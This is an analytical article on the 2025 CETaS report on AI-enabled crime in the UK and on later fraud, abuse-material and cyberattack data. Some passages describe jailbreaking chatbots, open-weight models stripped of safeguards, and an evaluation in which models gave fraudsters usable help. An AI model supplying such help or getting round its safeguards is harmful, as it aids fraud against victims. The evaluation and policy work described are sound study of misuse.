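# "AI and Serious Online Crime": the 2025 CETaS forecast of AI-enabled crime in the UK

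## The report of March 2025 and the evidence behind it

*AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) is a report by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) on how criminals use artificial intelligence and how the British police should respond. CETaS studies security policy at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It published the report on 31 March 2025 to help people in national security and law enforcement plan for the next five years. CETaS wrote that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage, but that there was widespread evidence of "a substantial acceleration". The evidence was clearest in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, romance scams and phishing, in which an offender poses as a trusted sender to obtain money or passwords.

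AI-enabled crime here means crime in which an offender uses an AI system to carry out, speed up or enlarge the offence. Most of the offences are old, but the tools are new, and two kinds come up constantly. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can write, translate, converse and produce computer code. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. If the model is open-weight, however, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers fixed in training) and run or alter it out of the developer's reach. The CETaS researchers were particularly concerned about new Chinese open-weight systems with fewer guardrails, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025).

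Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means illegal sexual imagery of children, whether photographed, altered or made with AI. The word "serious" in the report's title echoes a British policing category, serious and organised crime. Heeler (2026), in *Online crime as serious and organised crime*, notes that the category includes high-value fraud and cybercrime, though UK law left cybercrime out until 2015. The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads the work against serious and organised crime. By its own account, it works through a network of more than 75 organisations, including police forces, the intelligence community, regulators and local authorities. CETaS wanted a new AI Crime Taskforce within the NCA.

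The lead author was Joe Burton, professor of international security at Lancaster University. The university's official announcement, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, also names Ardi Janjeva, a senior research associate at the Turing, as an author. The Stack, a technology news site, counted four authors. Lancaster's repository lists *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) under Burton's name alone and classes it as externally funded and not refereed. That is normal for a policy report, but it means no journal's reviewers tested the claims before publication.

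### Four months of interviews

The research took four months. The team interviewed and consulted people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. Jeremy Werner, who writes for the AI audit firm BABL AI, also mentions expert workshops and AI-driven simulations (*AI-Driven Crime Escalates in Scale and Sophistication, Warns UK Security Report*, 2025).

Fraud investigators know which tricks turned up in last month's cases and which ones their unit could not handle, so interviews may capture this long before official statistics exist. Investigators can also point researchers to documented cases. But interviews cannot show what share of British frauds involved AI in 2024, or whether that share had doubled since 2023. Even a claim of growth needs two counts made in the same way at different times, and for most of these offences not even one existed. CETaS's own proposal implies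 that such counts were missing, since the taskforce's first job would have been to collate data from across UK law enforcement on criminals' use of AI.

Estimates of how much criminals use AI are likely to err in both directions. A phishing email that a language model has written well carries no mark of its origin, so investigators will miss a good deal of AI use. A deepfaked executive makes headlines around the world, and a handful of such cases can distort people's sense of what is typical. Surveys of practitioners have the same problem because they collect opinions. The Stack discussed the CETaS report alongside one by the software company Cognyte, in which 55% of the law enforcement agencies surveyed named AI chatbots as the main technology criminals used to boost crime.

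Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, count the CETaS report among a small number of important early studies of how criminals adopt AI. They add that such work necessarily records what defenders observe and does not study the attackers' own communities directly. For their own study, they read cybercrime forum posts from an archive of more than 100 million. They acknowledge that this method misses closed groups and the larger criminal organisations, which do not discuss their business on forums open to anyone.

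Researchers, practitioners and policy specialists discussed some of the same evidence at a workshop on 12 March 2025, nineteen days before the report was published. CETaS ran the workshop with PROBabLE Futures, a four-year research project on AI in the criminal justice system, and Lawal and Jones summarised it for Northumbria University in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*. The discussion covered a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong, romance scams and a count of AI-made abuse images. Participants described techniques spreading quickly across forums where offenders share prompts and training data as well as content. They disagreed about openly released models. Offenders had quickly misused early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but closed commercial systems raised worries about transparency and accountability. Participants agreed that neither self-regulation nor a ban on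 open-source development would be enough, and they favoured combining filtered training data, restrictions on prompts and moderation of outputs.

According to Werner's summary, the report draws on very different kinds of evidence: the Hong Kong fraud, AI-made abuse material, romance scams and chatbots sold to criminals.

### The Hong Kong video call

In January 2024 an employee in the finance department of a multinational's Hong Kong office joined a video conference with fake versions of the firm's UK-based chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then transferred HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million or £20 million) in 15 transactions. Police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests when Hong Kong Free Press (2024) covered the case a week later. The company was not publicly identified until May, when the London engineering and design firm Arup confirmed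 that it was the victim, as Fortune (2024) reported.

According to the police, the fraudsters collected video and audio of the people they meant to impersonate from YouTube and used deepfake software to copy their voices. They began with a phishing message, and the employee was suspicious until the call. The false finance chief spent most of the meeting issuing instructions and then ended it in a hurry, and police described the speech as a video that the fraudsters had generated (The Standard). This suggests a recording rather than a live imitation. The fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to support the story, and the money went to five local bank accounts within a week.

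The criminals used AI for one part of an otherwise conventional fraud. Fraudsters had long impersonated executives by email to get payments out of finance departments, and the usual advice to a doubtful employee was to speak to the boss in person or see the boss's face. The Hong Kong case shows that this check can fail and how much money can be lost when it does, but not how often it fails. Hong Kong police told reporters that they had never seen a fake video conference in such a scheme before (South China Morning Post). CETaS was still using the case as a leading example fourteen months later.

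### Counting abuse images

The evidence on child sexual abuse material included a count. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and works to have it removed, spent 30 days in the spring of 2024 reviewing one forum on the dark web, which is reachable only through software that hides users' identities. Its analysts found 3,512 AI-made items (IWF, *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online*, 2024). They judged 90% of the images they reviewed realistic enough to fall under the same law as real material. Lawal and Jones report both figures from the March workshop. Werner's summary of the CETaS report mentions a surge in such material but doesn't give the count.

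The 90% figure is as much a legal judgement as a technical one. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings, cartoons and other images that would not be mistaken for photographs. An AI-made image that passes for a photograph therefore falls under the 1978 Act, whether or not the child in it exists. But police trying to identify and protect a child must first find out whether the child is real. Some synthetic images involve real children. Workshop participants described offenders training models on images of actual victims, and blackmailing children with explicit fakes made from innocent photographs.

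An earlier IWF study, published in October 2023, also covered one month on one dark-web forum. Its analysts found 20,254 AI-made images and picked out 11,108 as potentially criminal. Twelve specialists then spent 87.5 hours reviewing those and classed 2,562 as criminal pseudo-photographs and 416 as criminal images of the other kind, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. Of these 2,978 criminal images, 86% were realistic enough for the 1978 Act. If the two reviews sorted images in the same way, the criminal total rose by about 18% in roughly half a year, and the realistic share, already high, rose slightly.

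The foundation also recorded a much steeper rise, of 380% between 2023 and 2024, in reports of AI-made material that it could act on, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). The two figures can both be accurate, because reports rise when there is more material and also when it appears where more people will come across it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* describes the imagery appearing increasingly on the open internet, which a forum count doesn't cover. The forum count is still the firmest evidence of the four, since trained analysts applied a legal test to every item they assessed, but it covers only one forum in one month.

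### Romance scams and the labour they take

In a romance scam, the offender invents a person, wins the victim's affection over weeks or months of messages, and then asks for money. Because this takes so long and most approaches fail, the offender's time limits the number of victims. A separate CETaS study examined how AI affects that limit. Its lead author, Simon Moseley, was a visiting research fellow at CETaS and principal data scientist at the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

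Decision Marketing's *Love hurts* reports that Moseley's team found fraudsters using AI at several stages of the process. They used deepfakes to build dating profiles and to supply audio and video, language models to improve their scripts, and translation tools to reach victims whose language they did not speak. The saving was clearest at the start, where AI-written introductions greatly cut the time and effort needed to approach potential victims. Later, people still had to steer the model's writing and correct its inconsistencies, which matter in a fraud that depends on a consistent life story.

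This result is more qualified than the phrase "AI-powered romance scam" suggests, and it is probably the most useful of the four for thinking about the future. AI had made it easier to start conversations with victims, but not to keep them going. A gang that can open ten times as many conversations gains little if it still needs a person to continue each one, unless the extra openings help it pick out the most promising victims, as they may well do. The saving would be much larger once models could maintain a persona for weeks without help. Moseley also saw a defensive use, since a model that can write a convincing scam might in future learn to recognise one.

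### Chatbots sold to criminals

The evidence is weakest for chatbots made for crime. Werner lists WormGPT and FraudGPT, language models that sellers advertised on dark-web forums and Telegram as tools for phishing and fraud. Criminals were also trying to retrain models for malicious purposes and to "jailbreak" mainstream chatbots by wording requests to get past the developers' restrictions.

People certainly sold such products, but the forum research gives reason to doubt that buyers got much from them. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 jailbreaking services and found only eight underlying systems behind them, so many sellers were relabelling the same few products. The services did produce basic malicious code and phishing messages. But when Hughes and colleagues read the forum discussions, they concluded that talk of "Dark AI" was mostly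 a shared pastime in which newcomers played at being hackers, and that its role in teaching hacking had been overstated. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts and other people's company. Advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but police and security firms, which come across a great many of them, could easily mistake them for a measure of harm.

### What the police could do about it

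"AI and Serious Online Crime" concluded that UK law enforcement was "not adequately equipped to prevent, disrupt or investigate AI-enabled crime" (The Stack). In Werner's summary, police capabilities were fragmented and underfunded and often lagged behind criminals' pace of innovation. This is the researchers' own judgement, though it draws on interviews with people inside the system. One interviewee's remark that "criminals don't care about regulation" illustrates the practitioners' view that new laws would not replace skilled staff and tools.

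Officials who say they lack resources are well informed but also have a stake in the answer, so an outside check is useful. The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, examined the NCA's National Data Exploitation Capability, a unit set up to make better use of the agency's data. Staff and even leaders were confused about how many people the unit was supposed to have, and the NCA gave inspectors contradictory figures. Five earlier internal reviews had called its resourcing an urgent problem, but none had produced a clear plan to fix it. This was only one unit, and it did not specialise in AI-enabled crime. But any response built on data would depend on a unit like it, so its problems support what the interviewees said.

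The police also had AI tools. At the March workshop, the PROBabLE Futures team presented a map of the tools in use or on trial across criminal justice, most of them in the early stages of offender management, intelligence and investigation. The published version, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025), covers 58 tools. About 64% of them analyse data and 26% generate new content, mostly by drafting witness statements and crime reports, taking notes, summarising and redacting. These uses are sensible and save officers' time, but they fall short of the proactive disruption of criminal networks that CETaS had in mind.

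## What the report predicted and how it can be checked

The CETaS forecast covers the five years to about the end of March 2030. It is based on an explanation of why criminals would use AI more. Other researchers have since produced evidence on parts of that explanation, so it is easier to check than the predictions themselves.

### The causes of growth

According to UKAuthority, CETaS attributed the acceleration to AI's ability to automate crime, augment it and scale it up quickly. Automation saves labour, as it did with the opening messages in romance scams. Augmentation improves an existing crime. For example, a cloned voice makes it easier to impersonate an executive, even if the fraud takes as long as before. Scale matters most for the forecast because it would let the same gang reach many more victims.

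Whether saved labour leads to more victims depends on what else limits the criminal business. Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage model, from earlier work by Anderson and colleagues, of how criminal uses of technology grow. A new use needs suitable preconditions, a way past barriers such as lack of skill, and a path to larger scale. Its growth then depends on bottlenecks, how well defenders respond, and saturation, when offenders compete for the same victims or resources. A language model helps with the writing, but much of the rest is dull administration, such as getting the money out and dealing with customers. Some romance scammers complained on the forums that they were losing victims to AI chatbots. The claim about scale is therefore most plausible for offences that consist mainly of sending messages. CETaS evidently recognised this problem, since it wanted the proposed taskforce to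 map the bottlenecks in criminals' adoption of AI.

In the abstract, CETaS adds that AI helps criminals exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities. Fraudsters have long exploited loneliness, fear and deference to authority, and a language model can adjust its tone to each victim and reply at any hour. This cause has the least direct evidence. To test it, researchers would have to compare how people respond to messages written by AI and by humans. They can't do this with case files, which leave out everyone who ignored the message.

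CETaS also expected AI to spread between states, companies and criminal groups, leading to more criminal innovation. This fits Hughes and colleagues' view that the cybercrime underground lacks the money and skills for original research but is good at adapting new kinds of attack, which come mostly from universities, security companies and governments. If so, criminal use should follow commercial use after a delay. Hughes and colleagues think new criminal markets are likely to emerge once ordinary firms manage to automate whole processes with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and misuse, also expects criminal exploitation to grow as companies release products with models compressed enough to run on a smartphone.

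The remaining cause is the supply of open-weight models with fewer safeguards, particularly Chinese ones. This matters only if safeguards hinder criminals, and there is some evidence that they do. In forum posts from after 2024, Hughes and colleagues found people discussing how hard it was to find a jailbreak that worked for more than a week. Users of open-weight models do not have this problem. When the AI Security Institute tested text models on fraud scenarios, "uncensored" open-weight models gave noticeably more help than models with safety training, though the Institute judged the help from current models limited overall. Open models have also become more capable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

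Yet most of the criminal use of AI that Hughes and colleagues saw involved mainstream, legitimate products, so many offenders evidently managed without unrestricted models. Open weights probably affect what a few determined offenders can attempt more than how many offenders use AI at all.

### Four predictions

Burton made the broadest prediction in Lancaster University's announcement, calling for law enforcement to be given the tools to disrupt criminal groups and warning that otherwise "we're set to see the rapid expansion of criminal use of AI technologies". The Stack attributes much the same warning to the institute, that without action the threat would accelerate further over the next five years. It mentions phishing, online fraud, ransomware and DDoS attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic.

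CETaS also expected fraudsters to refine their use of language models and deepfakes, "blending automated deception with strategic human oversight" (quoted by Connor Jones in The Register). This was a safe prediction, because the romance scammers in Moseley's study already divided the work between models and people in much this way. We would learn something new only from a measurable shift of work from people to machines.

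CETaS also made the more ambitious claim that future scams may use increasingly convincing AI interaction in real time, "reducing the need for direct human involvement". For that to happen, an AI model must hold some or all of the conversation itself. A live deepfake doesn't meet this condition, because it changes a fraudster's face or voice while the fraudster does the talking, so every call still occupies one person. The best evidence for the prediction would be records from a seized operation that showed how many victims each worker handled at once.

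Finally, the report predicts that criminals will use open-weight models for more advanced tasks. UKAuthority and Lancaster University describe this partly as something criminals were already doing, and neither explains which tasks count as advanced. Most of what police find will fall somewhere between writing a fluent phishing email, which surely isn't advanced, and breaking into a company's network from start to finish, which surely is.

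The abstract, Lancaster's announcement and the passages that Jones and The Stack quoted give no probability, growth rate or starting level for any of these predictions. CETaS used "will likely" for a prediction about fraudsters and "may" for one about scams, and a reader could take "may" to mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. The five-year forecast has no intermediate dates, so a prediction that had not come true by 2028 would not yet have failed.

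### The conditional warning

Burton warned that criminal use of AI will expand rapidly if the response stays weak. This can be tested only if the response does stay weak, and the warning is wrong if criminal use does not then expand rapidly. If the response is strong and criminal use stays low, the police could have prevented the expansion, or CETaS could have exaggerated the danger from the start, and the result would look the same. If criminal use expands despite a strong response, that would reflect badly on the response, but it would not test the warning because Burton made no prediction for that case.

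A warning of this kind is reasonable, since it is meant to make people act, but a defender could fit the forecast to either outcome by calling the response strong if crime fell and weak if crime rose. Preventing this requires judging the response on facts that do not depend on the crime figures: whether a taskforce exists, how many staff it has, and whether police forces send it data.

"Rapid expansion" is also loose. People were using AI more throughout the economy, so some growth among criminals was almost certain, and growth at the same pace as everyone else's would reveal little about crime. Baseline figures were still lacking in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI's risks, says that reported incidents are rising but that systematic data on how frequent or severe AI-enabled crimes are remain limited. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating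 AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) notes the same gap for fraud and cybercrime.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, police record 1,000 frauds in one year and 900 in a later year, while the share involving AI rises from 5% to 15%.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded frauds | 1,000 | 900 | down 10% |
| Share involving AI | 5% | 15% | tripled |
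| AI-enabled frauds | 50 | 135 | up 170% |
| Other frauds | 950 | 765 | down 19% |

Total fraud can fall by a tenth while AI-enabled fraud grows by 170%, from 50 cases to 135. Burton warned about criminal use of AI, so this rise would support the warning if the response had been weak. It would not show that AI had made fraud worse overall. AI-enabled frauds rose by 85 while other frauds fell by 185, which is what we would see if some fraudsters had switched to AI and others had given up. Showing that AI had added to crime would require an estimate of how many frauds would have happened without it.

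The rise might reflect better recognition of AI use rather than more crime. Suppose instead that there were 150 AI-enabled frauds in both years, and that investigators recognised a third of them as AI-enabled in the earlier year and nine-tenths in the later one. They would record 50 and then 135. Better training or a new box on a crime report form could have this effect. A central log of criminals' AI use, which CETaS recommended, would probably raise the recorded figure in its first years for the same reason.

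A fair test therefore needs the total number of offences, the number and share that are AI-enabled, and a fixed definition of "AI-enabled". It also needs an estimate of how much AI use investigators miss, which could come from re-examining a random sample of old cases with current methods. The test needs to measure losses too, because a count weights the £20 million Hong Kong transfer the same as a £50 theft. The most useful figure for checking the prediction about human involvement would be the number of victims per offender.

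Without such counts, researchers have looked for indirect signs. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI had given cybercriminals a real advantage, a secondary market in tools, adaptations and services would normally have appeared on the forums. They found no evidence of major structural disruption up to the end of 2025. They concede that the trade may have moved to Discord or Telegram, but would expect useful techniques to spread back to the forums.

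Mai tested how much language models would help a criminal with fraud and cybercrime tasks over several prompts, using scenarios that police partners and policy officials had been asked to validate. The models gave limited help without advanced jailbreaks. Researchers can repeat this kind of test on every new model, so it could give early warning of a change, but it cannot show how many offenders use the models.

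### Other forecasts

Others had expected AI-enabled crime to grow before CETaS did. In February 2019 University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies and the public sector to rate crimes that AI might make possible within about 15 years. Working in small groups, they rated each crime by the harm it would do, the criminal's gain, how feasible it was and how hard it would be to defeat. For each measure, they placed the crimes on a grid with few spaces at the extremes and more in the middle. The organisers published the results in 2020, describing 20 crimes in three bands of concern but giving the number of rated categories as 18.

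Fake audio and video of real people ranked first, with tailored phishing also in the highest band, and both choices seem justified after the Hong Kong call. But the same band included driverless vehicles as terrorist weapons, and the list of 20 crimes left out AI-made child sexual abuse material. By November 2024 Alex Murray, the national police lead for AI and a director at the NCA, said that paedophiles accounted for the greatest volume of criminal AI use. A ranking of this kind predicts which crimes will be worse than others, but not how common any of them will become.

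Murray also made a forecast, which The Guardian reported in *AI increasingly used for sextortion, scams and child abuse*. Murray said that criminal use of AI would probably become easier, more realistic and more widely available, and that it was reasonable to assume that by 2029 there would be "significant increases in all these crime types, and we want to prevent that". In one respect this is bolder than anything from CETaS, because it would count against the forecast if even one crime type failed to grow. But the aim of preventing the increases raises the same difficulty as Burton's warning.

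Thirteen days before CETaS published its report, Europol, the EU's police agency, released its four-yearly review, the *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025). Europol expected AI to accelerate organised crime in line with the technology's own rapid development. It treated live video deepfakes as a current threat, according to Corder's *Europol warns AI is making organized crime ‘more precise and devastating’* (2025). Its most dramatic claim, quoted in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold*, was that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". Because Europol wrote "could" and gave no date, nothing that happens by 2030 can prove this claim wrong. CETaS's prediction that scams will need fewer people is more modest and much easier to check.

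These forecasts all pointed in the same direction, but they were not independent. The NCA and the Home Office both sent people to the 2019 workshop, Murray worked for the NCA, and CETaS interviewed law enforcement officials in the UK and Europe. CETaS lacked a starting count, and the other forecasts did not supply one. Murray came closest when he called deepfake frauds against companies costly but rare and said he personally knew of dozens of cases in the UK.

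## Fraud, abuse material and cybercrime since the report

### Fraud

On 3 September 2026 the City of London Police released a partial national count of frauds involving AI in the first annual assessment from Report Fraud, the service through which victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report fraud and cybercrime. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the financial year 2025–26, up from 193 the year before, according to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*. Losses in those cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and the average loss rose from about £6,200 to about £10,000.

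Victims decided whether AI had played a part, which affects which frauds are counted. Investment fraud made up the largest share, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of trusted public figures endorsing a scheme. A victim who learns that such a video was fake has good reason to mention AI, but one who answered a well-written email has little reason to suspect it. Victims getting better at recognising AI may also explain some of the fivefold rise.

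Fraud as a whole grew much more slowly. The National Crime Agency's *SOC Online*, part of its 2026 strategic assessment, found no evidence of a substantial change in the overall threat during 2025. Reports peaked in July and October, then fell back to their level at the start of the year. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, put payment fraud losses for 2025 at £1.28 billion, and IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) quotes banks warning that criminals increasingly used deepfakes, cloned voices and synthetic identities. For the first half of 2026, UK Finance reported losses of £659.5 million, up 8% on a year earlier (Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026)).

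UK Finance divides these losses into authorised push payment fraud, where the criminal persuades victims to send the money themselves, and unauthorised fraud, where the criminal takes it without their consent. The most common kind of unauthorised fraud is card-not-present fraud, where the criminal uses someone's card details online or by phone. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from the published percentages.

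| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in which victims identified AI | 193 (2024–25) | 956 (2025–26) | up 395% |
| Losses in those reports | £1.2m (2024–25) | £9.6m (2025–26) | up 700% |
| Authorised push payment losses | about £259m (first half of 2025) | £316m (first half of 2026) | up 22% |
| Unauthorised losses | about £350m (first half of 2025) | £343.5m (first half of 2026) | down 2% |
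| Unauthorised cases | about 1.98m (first half of 2025) | 1.64m (first half of 2026) | down 17% |
| Card-not-present cases | 1.36m (first half of 2024) | 1.66m (first half of 2025) | up 22% |

It would be easy to wrongly credit AI with the rise in card-not-present cases. The National Crime Agency links the rise to stolen data, which criminals buy on online marketplaces and use for card purchases, and doesn't mention AI in this connection. Cases then fell, even though AI tools had improved. In the first half of 2026 there were 1.64 million unauthorised cases of all kinds, fewer than the card-not-present cases alone a year earlier. Card-not-present losses rose only slightly, from £412.5 million in 2024 to £423.5 million in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

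AI should matter most in authorised push payment fraud, because the criminal has to persuade someone to make the payment. Losses from this fraud rose by about £57 million in the first half of 2026, more than the net increase across all payment fraud. Losses that victims linked to AI rose by £8.4 million over a full year. The two sources cover different frauds, and victims surely miss some uses of AI, but they would have to miss a great many for AI to explain most of the increase.

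UK Finance blames technology companies, and in its annual report it traced two-thirds of authorised push payment scams to their platforms (Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026)). The banks it represents want stronger obligations on those companies, so they have an interest in blaming them. Scams that start on these platforms may also involve AI, since fake celebrity videos reach their victims through online advertising.

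Identity fraud is harder to judge. Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, recorded more than 220,000 cases in its National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, the most for any first half-year. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. The National Crime Agency says that criminals have used AI-generated documents to get past identity checks, so AI could well have contributed. But Cifas's total doesn't count these cases separately, and card losses from identity fraud fell by 12% in 2025.

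### How much help models give fraudsters

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of how much practical help language models would give a fraudster. The researchers chose three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. For each, they imagined a lone offender with few technical skills, one with technical skills, and an organised group. Every conversation had twelve prompts, which followed the crime from planning to expansion. Some conversations stated the criminal purpose openly and others gave an innocent one. The researchers fixed the wording in advance, so the prompts didn't change after a refusal, whereas a real criminal would rephrase the question.

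The team ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, and another language model graded the responses from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first, actionability, measured whether a response contained material that an offender could use. On this scale, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. The second scale measured whether a response went beyond what a web search would provide, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Experts judged what a search would find, but nobody ran the searches, and the team acknowledges that a measured comparison would strengthen the result.

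Two of the models were open-weight systems that other developers had retrained to remove their safeguards. These two gave ready-to-use material (a score of 4 or more) in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across all models. Even they kept traces of their safety training. When asked for invented backstories for dating profiles, one supplied them and advised the user to be "authentic and honest".

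The AI Security Institute says in its summary of the work, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, that the most helpful responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. This seems too strong. If all 14 models had supplied the same number of responses, the two uncensored ones would have produced a little over half of the ready-to-use material. They supplied less than an equal share of responses, because the researchers ran several of the other models at more than one reasoning setting. Ordinary models must therefore have produced a good part of the ready-to-use material. They also gave more help when the stated purpose was innocent, which raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points.

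The Institute's evaluation covered only text. Victims who tell the police that AI was used often describe videos, so the reassuring result is weak evidence about the AI-enabled fraud that victims notice most.

Another limitation is that the newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Mai's team found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to give more help, and suggested that safety training mattered more than capability. This is somewhat reassuring about models that still have their safeguards, but much less so about a strong open-weight model without them, because the two uncensored models in the test were small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. Repeating the test with an uncensored version of a leading 2026 open-weight model would be far more informative.

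A model can also help a fraudster by conversing with victims, which the Institute did not test. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations, along with five victims. Many such operations belong to criminal syndicates that traffic workers and force them to run the scams. The researchers found that the operations already used language models widely, and calculated that 87% of the labour consisted of routine conversational tasks suited to automation.

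They then ran a week-long blind trial in which participants exchanged messages with either a model or a human operator. Participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. Moseley had earlier found that AI saved labour mainly in the opening messages. This trial goes well beyond that by showing that a model can sustain the kind of conversation that used to require a worker, which CETaS's prediction of scams with less human involvement depends on. However, participants didn't have their savings at stake, many real scams last longer than a week, and the trial doesn't show how many gangs have replaced workers with models.

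The two studies are fairly consistent with each other. A scam operation already has its scripts and methods, so a chatbot's advice on how to commit fraud helps it little, but a chatbot that can hold hundreds of conversations may be very useful to it.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed child sexual abuse material in 312,030 reports in 2025, up 7% from 291,730 in 2024. The National Crime Agency says photo-realistic AI imagery contributed to the rise. The foundation also counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, about 1,000 (14%) more than in 2024. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one report can cover a page with many images and one image can appear on many pages. But reports rose by 20,300, so AI probably explains only a small part of the increase.

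Video changed far more. *NCA Issues Warning to Parents As Shared Child Photos Exploited by AI* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The widely quoted increase of 26,000% is correct, but it is so large because the 2024 figure was tiny. If the foundation used the same definitions for both totals, the number of AI-made still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders, or at least those whose material reaches the foundation, seem to have moved to video as soon as the tools could produce it convincingly.

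The videos are also more extreme. Analysts placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe of the UK's three categories, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Unlike offenders who film abuse, those who generate videos do not need access to a child and can depict whatever the model will produce.

In July 2026 the National Crime Agency and the foundation ran a campaign on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube warning parents about sharing pictures of their children. They also published guidance on checking privacy settings and asking relatives, schools and clubs not to post photographs. The foundation described a case in which criminals took pictures of pupils from a British school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them, and tried to blackmail the school for money.

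The National Crime Agency doesn't attribute the growth in other offences against children to AI. Its child protection centre received about 500 reports a month over the last three quarters of 2025, a 50% increase that came mainly from financially motivated sexual extortion and online grooming. The agency also thinks it highly likely that publicity campaigns led more extortion victims to come forward.

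A much larger figure comes from the United States, where the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house for reports of online child abuse, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, over 400,000 in the first half of 2025 and more than a million in 2025 as a whole. American law requires online companies to report apparent abuse material when they learn of it, so the reports are of suspected rather than confirmed offences. Several reports may concern the same file or user, and the total can multiply if one company starts scanning more thoroughly.

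The phrase "involving generative AI" is also broad. It can cover a person making an abusive image, a person uploading an existing photograph to a chatbot, or a company finding old photographs in its training data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data gathered for its AI models. Such photographs may well show real abuse, but nobody used AI to commit it. The foundation's counts are much smaller, but they are much better evidence of what offenders make because analysts have looked at the material.

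### Cybercrime

The most damaging cyberattacks in Britain in 2025 offer little evidence that AI had transformed cybercrime. Ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays, hit Marks & Spencer, the Co-op, Jaguar Land Rover and Collins Aerospace. The National Crime Agency cites an estimated cost to the economy of £1.9 billion. It describes criminals from English-speaking countries who used ransomware developed by others and talked their way into systems, helped by their native English and their understanding of the victims. It saw only incremental improvements in malicious software written by AI.

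Hughes and colleagues made the sceptical case in March 2026. They set out two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents let one person run an operation that now takes a gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants make it easier to start out in cybercrime, but the business stays much the same. They concluded that even vibercrime might overstate AI's effect so far. AI had mainly affected activities that criminals already automated heavily, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Skilled offenders used it for routine programming tasks such as checking code for errors.

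"AI and Serious Online Crime" also urges caution about other people's evidence. Security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend, and what experts achieve with a model in a laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals find worth doing. An older tool that already works may be cheaper. This is a good argument against inferring a crime wave from a demonstration, but it depends on prices, which can change quickly.

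Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reached a somewhat different view based on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how well users coordinated AI tools and the steps of an attack, now separated high-risk from low-risk users, and that technical skill no longer did. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught on its own service, so it cannot show how common such users are among criminals.

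The strongest evidence of change came on 3 November 2026, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software companies were using AI to find and fix far more vulnerabilities, and attackers could find them too. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

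Three weeks later the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Security professionals originally built such software to test their own defences. Attackers combined it with cheap, capable open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of these programs was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

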